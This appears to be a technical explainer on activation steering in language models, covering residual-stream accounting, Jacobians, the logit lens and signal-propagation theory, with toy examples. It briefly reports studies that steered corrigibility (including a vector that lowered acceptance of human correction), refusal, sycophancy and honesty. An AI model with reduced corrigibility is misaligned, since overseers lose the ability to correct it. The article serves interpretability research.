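# Predicting the downstream reach of activation steering from signal propagation across depth

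## What is activation steering, and what happens to a vector once it is added?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights. While the model processes a prompt, the user adds a fixed vector to its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A suitable vector can make the model write more cheerfully, refuse more requests, or keep bringing up weddings. The effect depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. The same vector can do nothing at one layer, work at another, and turn the output to nonsense at a third, so practitioners mostly try many layers and strengths and keep whatever works.

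An older body of theory describes how small disturbances grow or die out as they pass through a deep network. It ought to help with choosing a layer for a steering vector, which is done by trial and error, but nobody appears to have derived the best layer directly from it. The existing work consists of theory about idealised networks, measurements of disturbances in trained models, and steering experiments, and the links between them are partly guesswork. All of it relies on the same basic accounting, which starts with the structure of a transformer.

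### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that every layer reads from and adds to. In the early layers, it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the final layers, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a single fixed matrix can turn it into a prediction of the next token.

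In between sit $L$ blocks. Each contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Before either step a normalisation, written $\mathrm{N}$ below, rescales the input to a standard size. If $h_{k-1}$ is the stream entering block $k$, then

$$a_k = \mathrm{Attn}_k(\mathrm{N}(h_{k-1})), \qquad m_k = \mathrm{MLP}_k(\mathrm{N}(h_{k-1}+a_k)),$$

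$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + m_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

$F_k$ is just shorthand for everything block $k$ adds. Note that the normalisation acts only on the copy that the attention and MLP steps use. The stream itself carries on at whatever length it has. After the last block the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

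$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{N}(h_L)).$$

### Making a vector and adding it

Steering inserts one extra operation into this computation:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\ell$ the injection layer and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The addition happens between blocks $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, though papers differ by one in how they number layers.

The simplest way to compute $v$ uses only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model read a new prompt, a method they called activation addition. Given "I hate you because", the steered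 model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with love or hate, and those accidents end up in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged them out over many pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the behaviour they wanted and one for its opposite. With $\mathcal{D}$ the set of questions and $h_\ell(q,\cdot)$ the activation at the answer letter,

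$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{D}}\big[h_\ell(q,\text{wanted}) - h_\ell(q,\text{opposite})\big].$$

The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so this is also called a difference-of-means vector. In Llama 2 13B Chat, with the vector at layer 13, a multiplier of +1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. Sycophancy hardly changed, going from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector meant to increase it.

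A raw value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the added vector and the activation that receives it. Relative strength, $|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert/\lVert h_\ell\rVert$, is the ratio of these lengths. Some newer methods build this ratio into the steering rule. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives $v$ length one and adds $\alpha\lVert h_\ell\rVert v$, so $\alpha$ is the relative strength.

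### The direct path and the indirect path

Now follow the edit upward. Let $\tilde h_k$ be the stream after block $k$ in the steered run and $h_k$ the stream in an ordinary run on the same text. At the injection layer they differ by exactly $\alpha v$. Every later block adds something to both streams, and the two additions need not match, because the inputs no longer do. Unrolling the blocks one at a time gives

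$$\tilde h_L - h_L = \underbrace{\alpha v}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big[F_k(\tilde h_{k-1}) - F_k(h_{k-1})\big]}_{\text{indirect path}}.$$

This expansion is exact at any steering strength. The skip connections (the "$h_{k-1}+$" in each block) carry the direct path to the top unchanged. The indirect path is everything the later blocks do differently because of the edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives nearly the same expansion, except that its remainder term $R(\alpha)$ adds up the full output of the later blocks in the steered run. Most of that output would be there without steering, so subtracting $R(0)$ isolates the indirect path.

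The indirect path can cancel the direct path, or it can carry the whole steering effect. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read. An indirect path through such components cancels the direct one. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so the direct path stays at the positions that received the vector. Turner and colleagues aligned their vectors with the start of the prompt, so once the text runs past those positions, the vectors can steer the next word only through the indirect path.

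The indirect path is also hard to isolate because one edit to the stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at the same time, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out. (Queries and keys determine which tokens attention looks at, and values are what it copies.) These routes may contribute unequally. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces vectors that make a model refuse requests and finds that they act mainly through attention values, MLPs and the output layer. A vector added near the last layer has few routes left. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector injected just before the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, worked partly on the unembedding directly and partly through the final MLP. Attention contributed little, since a vector trained for the point just after the last attention step matched the original's mean accuracy of 38.8.

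### A network small enough to do by hand

Take a residual stream of two numbers, $(x, y)$, and three blocks. Normalisation and other tokens are left out to keep the arithmetic short.

- Block 1 copies $x$ into the second slot: it adds $(0, x)$.
- Block 2 erases half of $x$: it adds $(-x/2, 0)$.
- Block 3 adds $(0, y-4)$ if $y$ is above 4, and nothing otherwise.

The vocabulary has two words, "yes" with logit $y$ and "no" with logit $x$. The unsteered stream starts at $(2,1)$, moves to $(2,3)$, then to $(1,3)$, and then stays there, so the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.88.

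Now we add $v=(1,0)$ with $\alpha=2$ before block 1. The stream starts at $(4,1)$ and runs through $(4,5)$ and $(2,5)$ to $(2,6)$. The total change at the top, relative to the unsteered run, is $(1,3)$. The direct path contributes $(2,0)$. Block 1 contributes $(0,2)$ because it copied more, block 2 contributes $(-1,0)$ because it erased more, and block 3 contributes $(0,1)$ because $y$ passed its threshold. Most of the final change is in the second slot, where $v$ is zero.

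### Reach, gain, Jacobian and logit lens

Reach is how much an edit at one layer changes later activations and the model's output. The natural measure for activations is the length of the change $\Delta h_k = \tilde h_k - h_k$ at a later layer $k$. For the output, it is a distance between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

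Gain turns the first of these into a ratio, and relative gain corrects it for the length of the activations at each end:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\lVert\Delta h_k\rVert}{\lVert\alpha v\rVert}, \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{\lVert\Delta h_k\rVert/\lVert h_k\rVert}{\lVert\alpha v\rVert/\lVert h_\ell\rVert}.$$

A gain above 1 means the perturbation has grown. Researchers who study dynamical systems take the logarithm of such a ratio and divide by the number of steps, which yields a growth rate, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, carry this over to transformers by letting depth play the part of time. In the toy network, measured from the injection point to the top, the same vector at the same strength gives:

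| Where the vector goes in | Final stream | Indirect path | Gain | Relative gain | P("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | (1, 3) | – | – | – | 0.88 |
| before block 1 | (2, 6) | (−1, 3) | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| after block 1 | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| after block 2 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

To predict gains without running every edit, one needs derivatives. The layer-to-layer Jacobian $J_{\ell\to k} = \partial h_k/\partial h_\ell$ is the matrix that says how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters layer $k$, so that $\Delta h_k \approx \alpha J_{\ell\to k}v$. For a single block it has the form $I + \partial F_k/\partial h_{k-1}$. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection and the other term is the block's response, a split that *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses for its measurements. Over several blocks the matrices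 multiply:

$$J_{\ell\to L} = \Big(I+\frac{\partial F_L}{\partial h_{L-1}}\Big)\cdots\Big(I+\frac{\partial F_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}\Big).$$

Expanding the brackets gives an identity term, which is the direct path. For small edits, the sum of the other terms is the indirect path.

The Jacobian approximation depends on the added vector being small. In the toy network, the Jacobian from the bottom to the top, computed along the unsteered run, maps $(1,0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, which is exact for $\alpha=1$. For $\alpha=2$ it predicts $(1,2)$, but the true change is $(1,3)$, because block 3 contributes nothing until $y$ passes 4 and a derivative taken below that threshold doesn't capture its effect. Steering vectors are often large enough for this error to matter in practice. Jacobians are also commonly averaged over many prompts, but Ostrow and colleagues stress that the average need not behave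 like any of the individual matrices.

The logit lens is a cruder instrument. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate layer, as if the remaining blocks did not exist:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{N}(h_\ell)).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions move towards its final one, often getting close long before the last layer. Skip connections help explain this because they tend to keep all layers in the same coordinates. But a model could rotate its vectors at each layer and still compute exactly the same thing, which would make the lens useless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The Jacobian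 lens of Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplies the activation by an averaged Jacobian before the unembedding.

Passing a steering vector through the unembedding captures only the direct path. In the toy network, this gives "no" for $v=(1,0)$, but adding $v$ before block 1 pushes the model towards "yes", as the Jacobian correctly predicts.

### Three claims that are easy to mix up

Researchers can make three separate claims about a vector: that it changes later activations, that it changes the output, and that it changes the output as intended. They often present evidence for one as evidence for the others.

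A large change in the activations can vanish before the output. RMSNorm, the standard normalisation in many current models, completely removes an edit that ends up lengthening $h_L$ without changing its direction, and softmax removes one that raises every logit by the same amount. So a high gain does not guarantee reach at the output. Conversely, in the toy table, the injection after block 2 has a lower gain than the one before block 1 but moves the probability of "yes" much further, in the opposite direction.

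Steering can also change an output without controlling the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions whose answers "taboo", "normal" and "expected" were labelled A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters while keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. With the original lettering, steering shifted the log-likelihood margin towards the target answer by 4.63. With one reassignment, steering still shifted the margin towards the target's old letter by 3.07, but shifted it away from the target meaning by 0.97. Much of the apparent control over a social judgement was therefore a preference for a letter. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the effect followed the meaning. Testing only the original lettering would not have distinguished the two cases, because steering appeared to succeed in both.

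In the extreme case, overshoot, $\alpha$ is so large that the steering vector dominates the residual stream. The normalisation inside each block limits how much the later blocks can add, while the vector's direct contribution keeps growing with $\alpha$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then converge to $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(v)$, which does not depend on the prompt. Responses can become incoherent well before that limit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an honesty vector at layer 19 frequently produced incoherent responses once its norm exceeded the median activation norm at that layer.

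### One vector, many layers

Comparisons across layers usually change both the injection layer and the vector, because each layer gets a vector extracted from its own activations. Panickssery and colleagues also varied the layer alone, by injecting the vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 at other layers of the same model. The vector still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13. The effect dropped off steeply around layer 17.

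So the direction was not specific to its layer, yet four layers further up it had lost most of its effect. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it no longer affects the output. In the terms above, this would mean that the indirect path no longer contributes much. Alternatively, the vector may have been too weak relative to the activations higher up, because activations get longer with depth and the multiplier was not tuned for each layer. For the same reason, a vector with the right strength for layer 13 might be too strong in the earliest layers. Steady lengthening alone should weaken the effect gradually rather than suddenly, which somewhat favours the first explanation. But the second remains possible, because a block with a threshold, like block 3 in the toy network, can turn a gradual loss of strength into a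 sudden loss of effect.

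## What does theory say about how perturbations grow or shrink in deep residual networks?

The gain of a steering vector depends on a product of Jacobians, one for each block above the injection layer. This product has no simple formula for a trained model, but it becomes tractable when the weights are random, because thousands of random contributions in a wide layer average out and leave only a few numbers to track. Theorists studied such networks mainly to find out which ones would train. Training sends gradients backwards through the same Jacobians that carry a perturbation forwards, so results about exploding gradients also apply to gain.

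### Random networks without skip connections

The simplest case is a feedforward network, in which each layer replaces the previous activations instead of adding to them. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, gave such networks random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units per layer, and random biases of variance $\sigma_b^2$. Layer $k$ computes

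$$h_k = W_k\,\phi(h_{k-1}) + b_k,$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, for instance tanh. Each entry of $h_k$ adds up many independent random terms, so the entries follow a bell curve around zero, and their variance $q_k$ describes them completely. It obeys the recursion

$$q_k = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{k-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. For tanh, $q_k$ settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers, whatever the length of the input.

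Now feed the network two nearly identical inputs. From one layer to the next, the squared distance between them changes on average by the factor

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

The weights multiply squared distances by $\sigma_w^2$, and each unit multiplies the difference it receives by its own slope $\phi'$. Together, these effects multiply the squared distance between nearby inputs by $\chi$ at each layer. The inputs converge with depth when $\chi<1$ (the ordered regime) and separate when $\chi>1$ (the chaotic regime). Theorists call the boundary at $\chi=1$ the edge of chaos. Over $n$ layers, the squared distance changes by a factor of $\chi^n$, so the gain in distance is $\chi^{n/2}$.

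A worked case shows how much hangs on small differences in $\chi$. For $\phi=\mathrm{erf}$, an S-shaped function much like tanh, Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, derive closed formulas:

$$q^* = \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q^*}{1+2q^*} + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \chi = \frac{4\sigma_w^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+4q^*}}.$$

With $\sigma_w^2=1.41$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.17$, these give $q^*=0.75$ and $\chi=0.9$. Slightly larger weights and smaller biases, $\sigma_w^2=1.73$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.04$, leave $q^*$ at 0.75 but raise $\chi$ to 1.1. In a network of 32 layers, a small perturbation then has these gains at the top:

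| $\chi$ | Injected at layer 4 | Injected at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 3.80 | 2.14 |

In the ordered network, the later injection arrives almost twice as large as the earlier one, while in the chaotic network the earlier one is larger by a similar margin. Gain and relative gain are equal here because the activations keep the same length throughout.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, derived a depth scale from $\chi$. In the ordered regime, a squared difference shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $-1/\log\chi$ layers, or about 9.5 layers for $\chi=0.9$. This scale becomes infinite at the edge of chaos. They trained feedforward networks of many depths on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training worked only when the depth was not much larger than this scale.

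The factor $\chi$ applies only while the two inputs are close. In the chaotic regime, their correlation eventually settles at a value below 1 that depends on the weights and biases but not on how far apart the inputs began. This took about 20 layers in the simulations of Poole and colleagues. A tiny edit and a large one can therefore end up equally far from the original activations, and a large enough edit shrinks even though $\chi$ is above 1.

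### What skip connections change

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, repeated the calculation with skip connections and no normalisation. Each of their blocks applies a random matrix, a nonlinearity and a second random matrix, then adds the result to its input. A small perturbation's squared length now changes at block $k$ by

$$1 + \sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q_k}\,z)^2\big],$$

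where $\sigma_v^2$ sets the variance of the second matrix. The 1 comes from the skip connection. The block's response points in a random direction, as likely to oppose the perturbation as to reinforce it, so on average it only adds squared length. The ordered regime therefore disappears, and a random residual network cannot shrink a typical small perturbation in absolute terms.

How fast the perturbation grows depends on what happens to the second term at greater depth. If it stays constant, the factors multiply to an exponential. If it falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, the logarithm of the product grows as $\sqrt{k}$, which gives a "stretched" exponential. If it falls as $1/k$, the logarithm of the product grows only as $\log k$, which gives a power law. Yang and Schoenholz prove that all of these occur:

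| Nonlinearity | Squared length of the stream at depth $k$ | Second term at block $k$ | Squared gain from layer $\ell$ to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | exponential in $k$ | constant | exponential in $L-\ell$ |
| tanh | proportional to $k$ | $\propto 1/\sqrt{k}$ | about $e^{A(\sqrt{L}-\sqrt{\ell})}$ |
| $x^a$ for $x>0$, with $\tfrac34<a<1$ | $\propto k^{1/(1-a)}$ | $\propto 1/k$ | $\propto (L/\ell)^R$, $R=\frac{a^2}{(1-a)(2a-1)}$ |

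(The constant $A$ depends on the weight and bias variances.)

In the tanh row, every block adds about the same squared length because the output of tanh never exceeds 1 in size, so the stream's squared length grows in proportion to depth. Units in later blocks therefore receive larger inputs, and most end up on the flat parts of the curve, where a small change to the input barely changes the output. Only units whose input falls near zero still respond, and their share falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$. ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, has no upper limit. Half of its units respond with slope 1 however large the stream becomes, so the second term stays at $\sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2/2$. In simulations, the ReLU networks overflowed the computer's number range after around 100 layers.

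The stream also grows, so these gains are much smaller relative to it. In the ReLU network, the squared lengths of the stream and the perturbation grow by essentially the same factor per block, so relative gain stays near 1. With $a=0.8$, the leading power laws predict that the squared length of a perturbation injected at layer 4 of 32 grows by a factor of 65,536 by the top, while the stream's grows by a factor of 32,768, so the relative gain is $\sqrt2$.

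Larger differences behave differently from small ones. For two inputs that start a finite distance apart, Yang and Schoenholz find that one minus their cosine similarity falls as $1/k^2$ with depth $k$ in ReLU networks, so their distance relative to the stream falls as $1/k$. This happens because a large edit switches some units on or off, and those units pass on less of the difference. In tanh networks the cosine similarity instead approaches a fixed value below 1, so small relative differences grow and very large ones shrink. The remaining deviation falls slowly, as $k^{-\delta}$ with $\delta$ between 0.36 and 0.5, so cutting it tenfold takes a network between 100 and about 560 times deeper. Residual networks therefore "hover over the edge of chaos", as Yang and Schoenholz put it, and keep much of the original geometry at realistic depths.

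They also trained grids of these networks on MNIST. The growth of gradients predicted which initial weights gave the best test accuracy for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks, where the best predictor was how far apart the network pushed two different inputs. No single propagation statistic predicted performance for every nonlinearity, even in this idealised setting.

### Adding normalisation

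Normalisation alone doesn't prevent this growth. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that rescale each unit using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Without skip connections, gradients in these networks grow exponentially with depth, whatever the weight variance or nonlinearity.

Combining normalisation with skip connections works much better. If each block normalises its input, its output has roughly the same variance at every depth, so the stream's variance grows roughly linearly with depth. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) puts the variance of the input to block $\ell$ at about $\ell$. Later blocks therefore add little compared with what the skip connection already carries. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2018)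 tracks a normalised sensitivity close to relative gain. In simulated stacks of 500 such blocks, this sensitivity followed a power law in depth, because each new block's share of the total variance falls as $1/(\ell+1)$.

Doshi and colleagues made this precise with partial Jacobians, their name for layer-to-layer Jacobians. Their main statistic is the squared size of this matrix, averaged over random initial weights and scaled so that it equals the mean squared gain over all directions. They multiply the skip connection by a strength $\mu$ and apply normalisation before the nonlinearity. For a deep network, the mean squared gain then changes by a factor of $e$ every $\xi$ layers, where

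$$\xi = \frac{1}{\big|\log\big[(1-\mu^2)\,c+\mu^2\big]\big|}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]}{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]+\sigma_b^2}.$$

The ratio $c$ compares how strongly a block's output responds to changes in its normalised input with the size of that output. With $c=0.5$, the depth scale $\xi$ is 1.4 layers without a skip connection, 10 layers at skip strength $\mu=0.9$, and infinite at $\mu=1$. At $\mu=1$, the dependence on depth follows a power law instead of an exponential for every choice of initial weights. In training experiments on a 100-block MLP-Mixer, an image model, networks with $\mu=1$ trained well from various initialisations, while those with $\mu=0.5$ trained well only near the critical boundary.

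The scale of each block's output also matters. In *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets*, Fischer, Dahmen and Helias (2024) multiplied this output by a factor $\rho$ in networks with saturating units and no normalisation, then calculated how much a small change in the input's variance changes the output's variance. If $\rho$ is too small, the signal uses only a small part of each unit's range, and if it is too large, the units saturate. The output variance is most sensitive at an intermediate $\rho$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$ in deep networks. This agrees with the values between 0.1 and 0.3 that practitioners had found by trial and error. However, the calculation covers changes in the signal's size, while a steering vector mostly changes its direction.

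### Attention

Because attention mixes tokens, stacked attention layers can make the vectors of all tokens the same, a problem called rank collapse. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that rank collapse makes the gradients of the queries and keys vanish at initialisation. Scaling down each block's output according to the network's depth prevents the collapse.

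Rank collapse happens when attention spreads evenly over all tokens. The opposite failure, entropy collapse, happens when attention concentrates on very few tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) maps both in a 60-layer version of the language model BERT and finds a range of initial weights between them where training works. Models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train, as the theory predicted.

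The result closest to steering comes from Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*. It covers the pre-normalised architecture of most current language models at random initial weights, with attention spread evenly and all tokens equally long and equally similar to one another. The squared length of the stream again grows in proportion to depth. The mean squared gain from block $\ell$ to the last block $L$ follows a power law:

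$$\text{mean squared gain}\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{L}{\ell}\Big)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta=\frac{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2}{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2+\sigma_{OV}^2}.$$

Here $\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2$ is the variance that an MLP adds to the stream and $\sigma_{OV}^2$ is the variance that an attention step adds, so $\zeta$ is the MLPs' share of the total variance the blocks add. Attention increases the stream's norm but hardly contributes to the gain, because averaging over many tokens dilutes a change to any one of them. For the standard initial weights of a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens, the formula gives $\zeta=2/3$.

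Alekseev compared the full recursion's predictions with Jacobians measured in untrained 128-block vision transformers on CIFAR-100 images. In the middle and deep blocks, the prediction was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurement. It was less accurate in early blocks and with large attention weights. Replacing the normalisation with a tanh-like function brought back the stretched exponential of tanh networks because, as in those networks, most units saturate and only a shrinking share still responds. The power law therefore depends on dividing by the stream's length, not just on keeping a block's inputs bounded.

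### A simple model of relative gain

The pre-normalised case is short enough to derive in full. Let the stream entering a block have squared length $s^2$, and let every block add an output of squared length $g^2$ from random weights that are independent of everything below. In thousands of dimensions, a random output is almost perpendicular to the stream, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths add:

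$$s^2 \;\to\; s^2+g^2 = s^2\Big(1+\frac{g^2}{s^2}\Big).$$

Now add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the stream. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, so what matters to the block is the perturbation's relative size, $\lVert\delta\rVert/s$. (Normalisation also removes any part of $\delta$ that only lengthens the stream, but for a random direction that part is negligible.) The block's output then changes by a squared length of $c\,g^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2/s^2$, where $c$ is the same response ratio as before. This change also points in a random direction, so it adds to the perturbation in the same way:

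$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \;\to\; \lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big(1+c\,\frac{g^2}{s^2}\Big).$$

Dividing the second rule by the first shows how the squared relative size changes at each block. It rises if $c$ is above 1 and falls if $c$ is below 1.

If the stream starts near zero, $s^2=g^2k$ after $k$ blocks, and the two factors become $1+c/k$ and $1+1/k$. From layer $\ell$ to layer $L$, the second multiplies to exactly $L/\ell$. The first multiplies to about $(L/\ell)^c$, because $\log(1+c/k)$ is close to $c/k$ and the sum of $1/k$ is close to $\log(L/\ell)$. Therefore

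$$\text{gain}^2\approx\Big(\frac{L}{\ell}\Big)^{c}, \qquad \text{relative gain}^2\approx\Big(\frac{L}{\ell}\Big)^{c-1}.$$

The table compares injection at layers 4 and 16 of a 32-layer model, using values of $c$ invented for illustration.

| $c$ | Injection layer | Gain | Relative gain | Direct path's share of final squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.68 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 71% |
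| 1.5 | 4 | 4.76 | 1.68 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 35% |

The last column is one divided by the squared gain, because the direct path carries the injected perturbation to the top without changing its length. With $c=1.5$, almost all of an early injection's effect at the top comes from how later blocks respond to it.

Whether layer 4 or layer 16 has more reach can depend on whether relative or raw strength is held fixed, so a comparison of layers needs to state which. At equal relative strength, layer 16 has more reach by a factor of 1.41 if $c=0.5$, and layer 4 has more by the same factor if $c=1.5$. At equal raw strength, layer 4 has more reach in both cases, by factors of 1.41 and 2.83, because the residual stream has a smaller norm there and the same vector is relatively larger.

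$c$ depends on what the blocks compute. It is exactly 1 for linear and ReLU blocks without biases. Biases lower it because they add length that does not depend on the input. For example, a ReLU block whose bias variance is half its weight variance has $c=0.5$. Stronger nonlinearity raises it, to 1.23 for erf blocks without biases. Many current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the residual stream. If both functions are random and linear, $c=2$, because a perturbation affects the product through each factor.

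For a whole transformer block, $c$ is the average over its parts, weighted by the squared length of each part's output. Alekseev's exponent $\zeta$ is this average, with $c=1$ for the ReLU MLP and roughly 0 for attention. At the vision transformer's $c=2/3$, a perturbation from layer 4 of 32 has a gain of 2 but a relative gain of only 0.71. Replacing the ReLU MLP with the simplified gated one, while keeping its share of the output, would raise $c$ to 4/3, and relative gain would then rise with depth. So the theory alone does not determine whether a transformer amplifies perturbations in relative terms.

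The number of tokens that receive the vector also matters. The value near 0 for attention holds for a change to a single token, or for independent changes to many. Steering often adds the same vector at every position, in which case averaging over tokens does not dilute it. Solving Alekseev's full recursions for that case gives $c=1$ for attention at large depth, and the ReLU transformer as a whole also has $c=1$. Steering every token should therefore reach further than the single-token exponent suggests, even when measured per steered token.

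The power law depends on the assumption about the stream's length. If the token embeddings have as much squared length as eight blocks add, the ratio $L/\ell$ for layer 4 drops from 8 to 3.3, and the differences between layers shrink. If each block instead adds more than the last, so that $g^2/s^2$ stays constant, relative gain changes exponentially with the number of blocks. Only measurements of activation length in trained models can show which assumption is more accurate.

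With steady growth of the kind in the table, however, the model predicts that moving the Llama 2 vector of Panickssery and colleagues from layer 13 to layer 17 at equal raw strength reduces the gain by only about 6% for $c=0.5$ and 18% for $c=1.5$. The steep drop they saw must depend on something that random blocks lack.

### From random networks to steering vectors

In the random model, a block's response to a perturbation has no preferred direction, so it never systematically erases what came before. Trained blocks are not independent of the stream. A trained block can learn to write the negative of what it reads, which would push the gain below 1, or to reinforce the same direction as the blocks around it. Training can change propagation very quickly. In the batch-normalised networks of Yang and colleagues, a single optimisation step sharply reduced the spread of gradient sizes.

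Some theory covers trained weights, but only by bounding the worst case. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) derives limits that hold for every set of weights within a permitted range. For pre-normalised blocks, the limit on gradient growth is exponential in depth, because it allows every block to amplify the same direction by the maximum amount. Random weights give a power law, so the worst permitted network is far from the typical untrained one. Neither theory predicts where a particular language model falls.

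The averages also don't show how much the network amplifies a particular direction. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the later layers amplify one direction tenfold while leaving all others unchanged. The mean squared gain is then 1.02, barely above the value of 1 for a network that amplifies nothing. Researchers choose steering vectors that separate two behaviours, and later layers may well be unusually sensitive to such directions, or unusually insensitive if the vector captures a difference that the model no longer uses.

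*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) shows that the largest growth rate of a perturbation also depends on the input in networks of finite width and depth. Even where the average growth rate is zero, some inputs can have large positive rates. A steering vector with a moderate average gain could therefore have a far larger effect on certain prompts.

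The growth laws for small perturbations assume that the edit doesn't change the stream's length. At a relative strength of 0.1, adding a perpendicular vector lengthens the stream by only 0.5%, so the assumption is harmless. At a relative strength of 1, the stream becomes 41% longer, so after normalisation the next block receives the original stream at 71% of its usual size. For a perpendicular edit, this shrinkage grows with the square of the strength, so a Jacobian computed on the unsteered run, which captures only linear effects, does not include it.

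## Why is the same vector too weak at one layer and too strong at another?

A steering vector of fixed norm has less effect as the norm of the residual stream grows. Its effect at a given layer therefore depends partly on how quickly activation norms grow with depth, which random-network theory does not determine for trained models.

### How much activations lengthen with depth

Two sets of measurements cover six models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares five layers in each of three base models and stops before the final layers, where the activation mostly reflects the token the model is about to output. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports the growth over the range of layers it analyses.

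| Model | Growth in mean activation length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 3.1× | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7× | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | 8.8× | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3× | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5× | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4× | *Intrinsic Structure* |

Activation lengths also differ between models at the same stage. At each of the five layers, activations in GPT-J and Pythia are between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as in Llama, so a vector of a given length is larger relative to Llama's activations than to those of the other two models.

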